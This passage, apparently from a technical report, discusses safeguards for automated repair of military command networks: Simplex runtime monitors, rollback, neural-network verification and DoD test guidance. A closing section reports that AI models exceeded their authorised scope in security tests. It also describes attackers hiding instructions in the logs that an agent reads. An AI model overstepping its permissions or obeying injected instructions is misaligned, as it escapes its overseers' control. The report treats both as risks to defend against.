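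Relays that join or leave a route also need to be updated in the right order. *The Augmentation-Speed Tradeoff for Consistent Network Updates* (2022) describes a method that updates a joining relay before the nodes that will send traffic to it, and a leaving relay only after the other nodes have stopped using it.

A stricter standard requires every packet to follow either the whole old path or the whole new one. *Optimal Consistent Network Updates in Polynomial Time* (2016) gives an efficient method for finding the shortest safe sequence, if one exists. The relay example has no safe sequence, because changing any one node first creates a path that is neither old nor new. Each node would instead have to store both sets of instructions, and the company would mark each packet "old" or "new". This uses more memory, and the company can't start marking packets "new" until both relays have confirmed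 they are ready.

Under the looser standard, which only requires avoiding loops, finding the quickest update can take a lot of computing. *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (2026) reports that this difficulty begins with updates of only two rounds. In a battle, a slower sequence that the software can find at once may be better.

Automatic rollback helps when a change cuts off the person or program that made it. NETCONF, a public standard for configuring network equipment, includes a "confirmed commit", in which a device applies new settings but restores the old ones unless it receives a second command within a set time, ten minutes by default. If the new settings break the connection, the second command can't arrive, so the device returns to the old settings without anyone having to intervene.

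Rollback has its own dangers in a damaged network. If six radios apply a change and jamming stops the confirmation from reaching two of them, four keep the new settings and two return to the old ones. The network has to be safe with that mix of settings too. Rollback also can't restore a route through a relay that the enemy has destroyed since the change.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

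The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the system. A monitor watches the system's behaviour and switches control to a simpler, well-tested controller before the system becomes unsafe.

The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) explains this with two sets of states. The safe region contains every state the designers accept. The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.

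For example, a brigade might require that no server exceed 100% of its capacity. The simple controller reduces the load by dropping map images and supply reports, which takes two minutes to have an effect. If the load grows by at most five percentage points a minute, it can rise by ten points in that time, so the recovery region ends at 90%. If the monitor measures the load only once a minute, the load can rise another five points between measurements, so the monitor has to intervene as soon as it measures more than 85%.

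This guarantee depends on the limit of five points a minute. If a strike destroys a second server and all its traffic moves at once, the load could jump by 30 points and pass through the recovery region before the monitor takes its next measurement.

It can also be hard to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The monitor allows a command only if the backup would still have a safe plan afterwards. Otherwise the system follows the last safe plan it stored. In simulation, this method prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. A command network could likewise allow a reorganisation only after checking that it would still have a safe fallback.

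A shield is a narrower safeguard. It blocks any single action that would break a set of rules, such as the limits a commander approves before a battle.

### One change refused and one accepted

Suppose a strike destroys vehicle A, which ran a brigade's map service and one of two copies of its fire-order service. The other copy runs on vehicle B. Vehicles B, C and D are running at 50%, 40% and 60% of their capacity. The map service will add 25 percentage points to the load of whichever vehicle takes it, and a copy of the fire-order service will add 15. B and D share a generator.

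The policy first proposes D for the fire-order copy, because D already holds most of the data and could start in 20 seconds. Its second choice is C, which would take 90 seconds.

| Rule | Fire orders to D, map to C | Fire orders to C, map to B |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicle above 80% load | Highest load is 75%: pass | Highest load is 75%: pass |
| The two fire-order copies have separate power | B and D share a generator: fail | B and C have separate generators: pass |
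| Every battalion can reach brigade headquarters | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |

The software then starts the new copy on C and waits for C to confirm that its data is up to date before listing it as the standby. It moves the map service last. If C doesn't confirm within three minutes, the software deletes the unfinished copy and tries another option. Fire orders continue to run on B throughout.

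The refusal adds a 70-second delay, during which a hit on B would stop the service, but afterwards the loss of one generator can't stop both copies. The delay is probably worthwhile, though a commander who expected another strike within a minute might prefer D as a temporary standby. If nobody had recorded the shared generator, the monitor would have passed the first proposal too, much like the checker that counted one physical link as two paths.

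### Where these safeguards stop working

A monitor can only check the nodes it can reach. If jamming separates C and D from B, a monitor on C's side might classify both fire-order copies as lost and approve two new ones. The brigade would then have two separate fire-order services, each satisfying the rules on its own side of the partition. Because the monitor can't tell whether B is still running, it should not count on B as a backup, nor should it replace B as the authority for fire orders without a quorum.

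The monitor and the simple controller can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault stops the simple controller or the module that decides when to switch, the guarantee no longer holds. A strike on the vehicle carrying them has the same effect.

Extra copies help if they run on different vehicles, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copying doesn't protect against correlated faults or mistakes in the design. The backup plan may also depend on a machine that the enemy has since destroyed, so the monitor has to keep checking that the plan is still possible.

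After heavy damage, there may be no available configuration that satisfies every rule. A monitor that can only reject configurations would then leave the network broken. People therefore need to decide in advance which rules the software may give up first. In the example, they might accept a shared generator before they accept having no standby for fire orders.

The rules take work to write. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use. Plain language is often too vague to define a rule. Brown and colleagues found that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" can have at least four meanings. If one battalion can reach both artillery batteries and another can reach neither, the battalions "can reach the artillery" if that means at least one battalion can, but not if it means every battalion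 can. A rule that every unit must stay connected would also endanger a unit keeping radio silence.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove that a learned policy has a particular property before anyone uses it. A verifier takes a neural network, a range of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it fails.

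Suppose a tiny network calculates

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never falls below 0. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Treated separately, the terms allow an output as low as −0.5, so this first calculation proves nothing. The verifier then splits the range. For x up to 0.5, the second term is always 0 and the first is never negative. For x from 0.5 up, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5. The output can't fall below 0 in either half, which completes the proof. Large networks may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

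*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

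The networks in the competition ranged from very small ones to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. PhyGAIL is 2.78 megabytes, or about 700,000 parameters at four bytes each, so its size alone wouldn't rule out verification. Qwen3-8B, the language model that directs CyberOps-Bots, is almost 60 times as large as the image classifier.

Many of the tasks are also narrower than the question a commander would ask. They test whether a slight change to one input, such as faint noise in an image, can change the network's answer. For a repair policy, the equivalent would be whether a small error in one load measurement can change its choice. Even if a proof ruled that out, the choice could still be a bad one, and the policy could still fail under a different pattern of damage.

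One group of tasks, called cersyve, comes closer to what checking a repair policy would require. The tasks are to determine whether a control system that starts in a safe state will stay safe, anywhere within set limits. Their neural networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Two to six numbers describe the state of the system, whereas a damaged network of 50 nodes needs at least 50 numbers to describe its state.

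Some questions remain too hard even at moderate sizes. While one set of tasks was being prepared, α,β-CROWN worked on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of almost 17 minutes per question. It ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% of those about one classifier.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs so that a separate program can check their answers.

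### What US defence test guidance covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It requires test data that the developers never see, including unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. It also tells testers to consider that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Both rules would suit a repair policy, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

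The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers a wider choice of methods, including runtime assurance, formal verification, adversarial testing and failure path testing. It warns that "black box" components perform unpredictably in untested situations. But the guidebook covers systems that act physically, so it would apply to a policy that flies relay drones to new positions but probably not to one that only moves services between servers.

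Another guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for early tests of emergent behaviour and of whether users trust a system to the right degree. Programme managers can borrow from all three documents. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning and the autonomy guidebook probably excludes network reorganisation, so the two leave a gap for a policy that learned by reinforcement to reorganise a network.

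### Agents with administrator rights

A language-model agent that repairs a network may need powerful permissions, such as restarting servers or changing routes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had gone beyond their authorised scope during security tests. The tests didn't involve network repair, but they show why an army shouldn't rely on a model to stay within its limits.

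In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues surveyed research on agents that run networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read records and help with diagnosis, but much less for agents that change configurations or run the whole repair loop. For self-healing systems, they recommend a narrow set of permitted actions, continuous monitoring, automatic rollback and regular audits. They present this as a design template, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

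Bilal and colleagues also want the checks to be independent of the model. An agent reads logs, repair tickets and messages, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. If the only safeguard is an instruction to leave the firewall alone, the model may follow the attacker's instructions instead. Removing the agent's permission to change the firewall is a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the model has read, because the firewall will reject the command.

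A repair agent's account might let it read all health data, restart five listed services and submit route changes to a checker. The account would not let it change its own permissions, edit the logs or switch off the monitor, and the account would expire at the end of the mission. Administrators would also have to keep other passwords off the machines the agent can read, or it could use them to log in to a more powerful account.

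Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound checker enforces only the rules it contains. It can't guarantee a good result if its information is out of date, if it has a bug, or if a machine fails to carry out the approved command. Its location also matters. If the checker runs at headquarters and jamming cuts the link, a careful design blocks every change, so the cut-off unit gets no automatic repair when it may need it most. The unit therefore needs its own copy of the checker, on a machine that the agent can't control.
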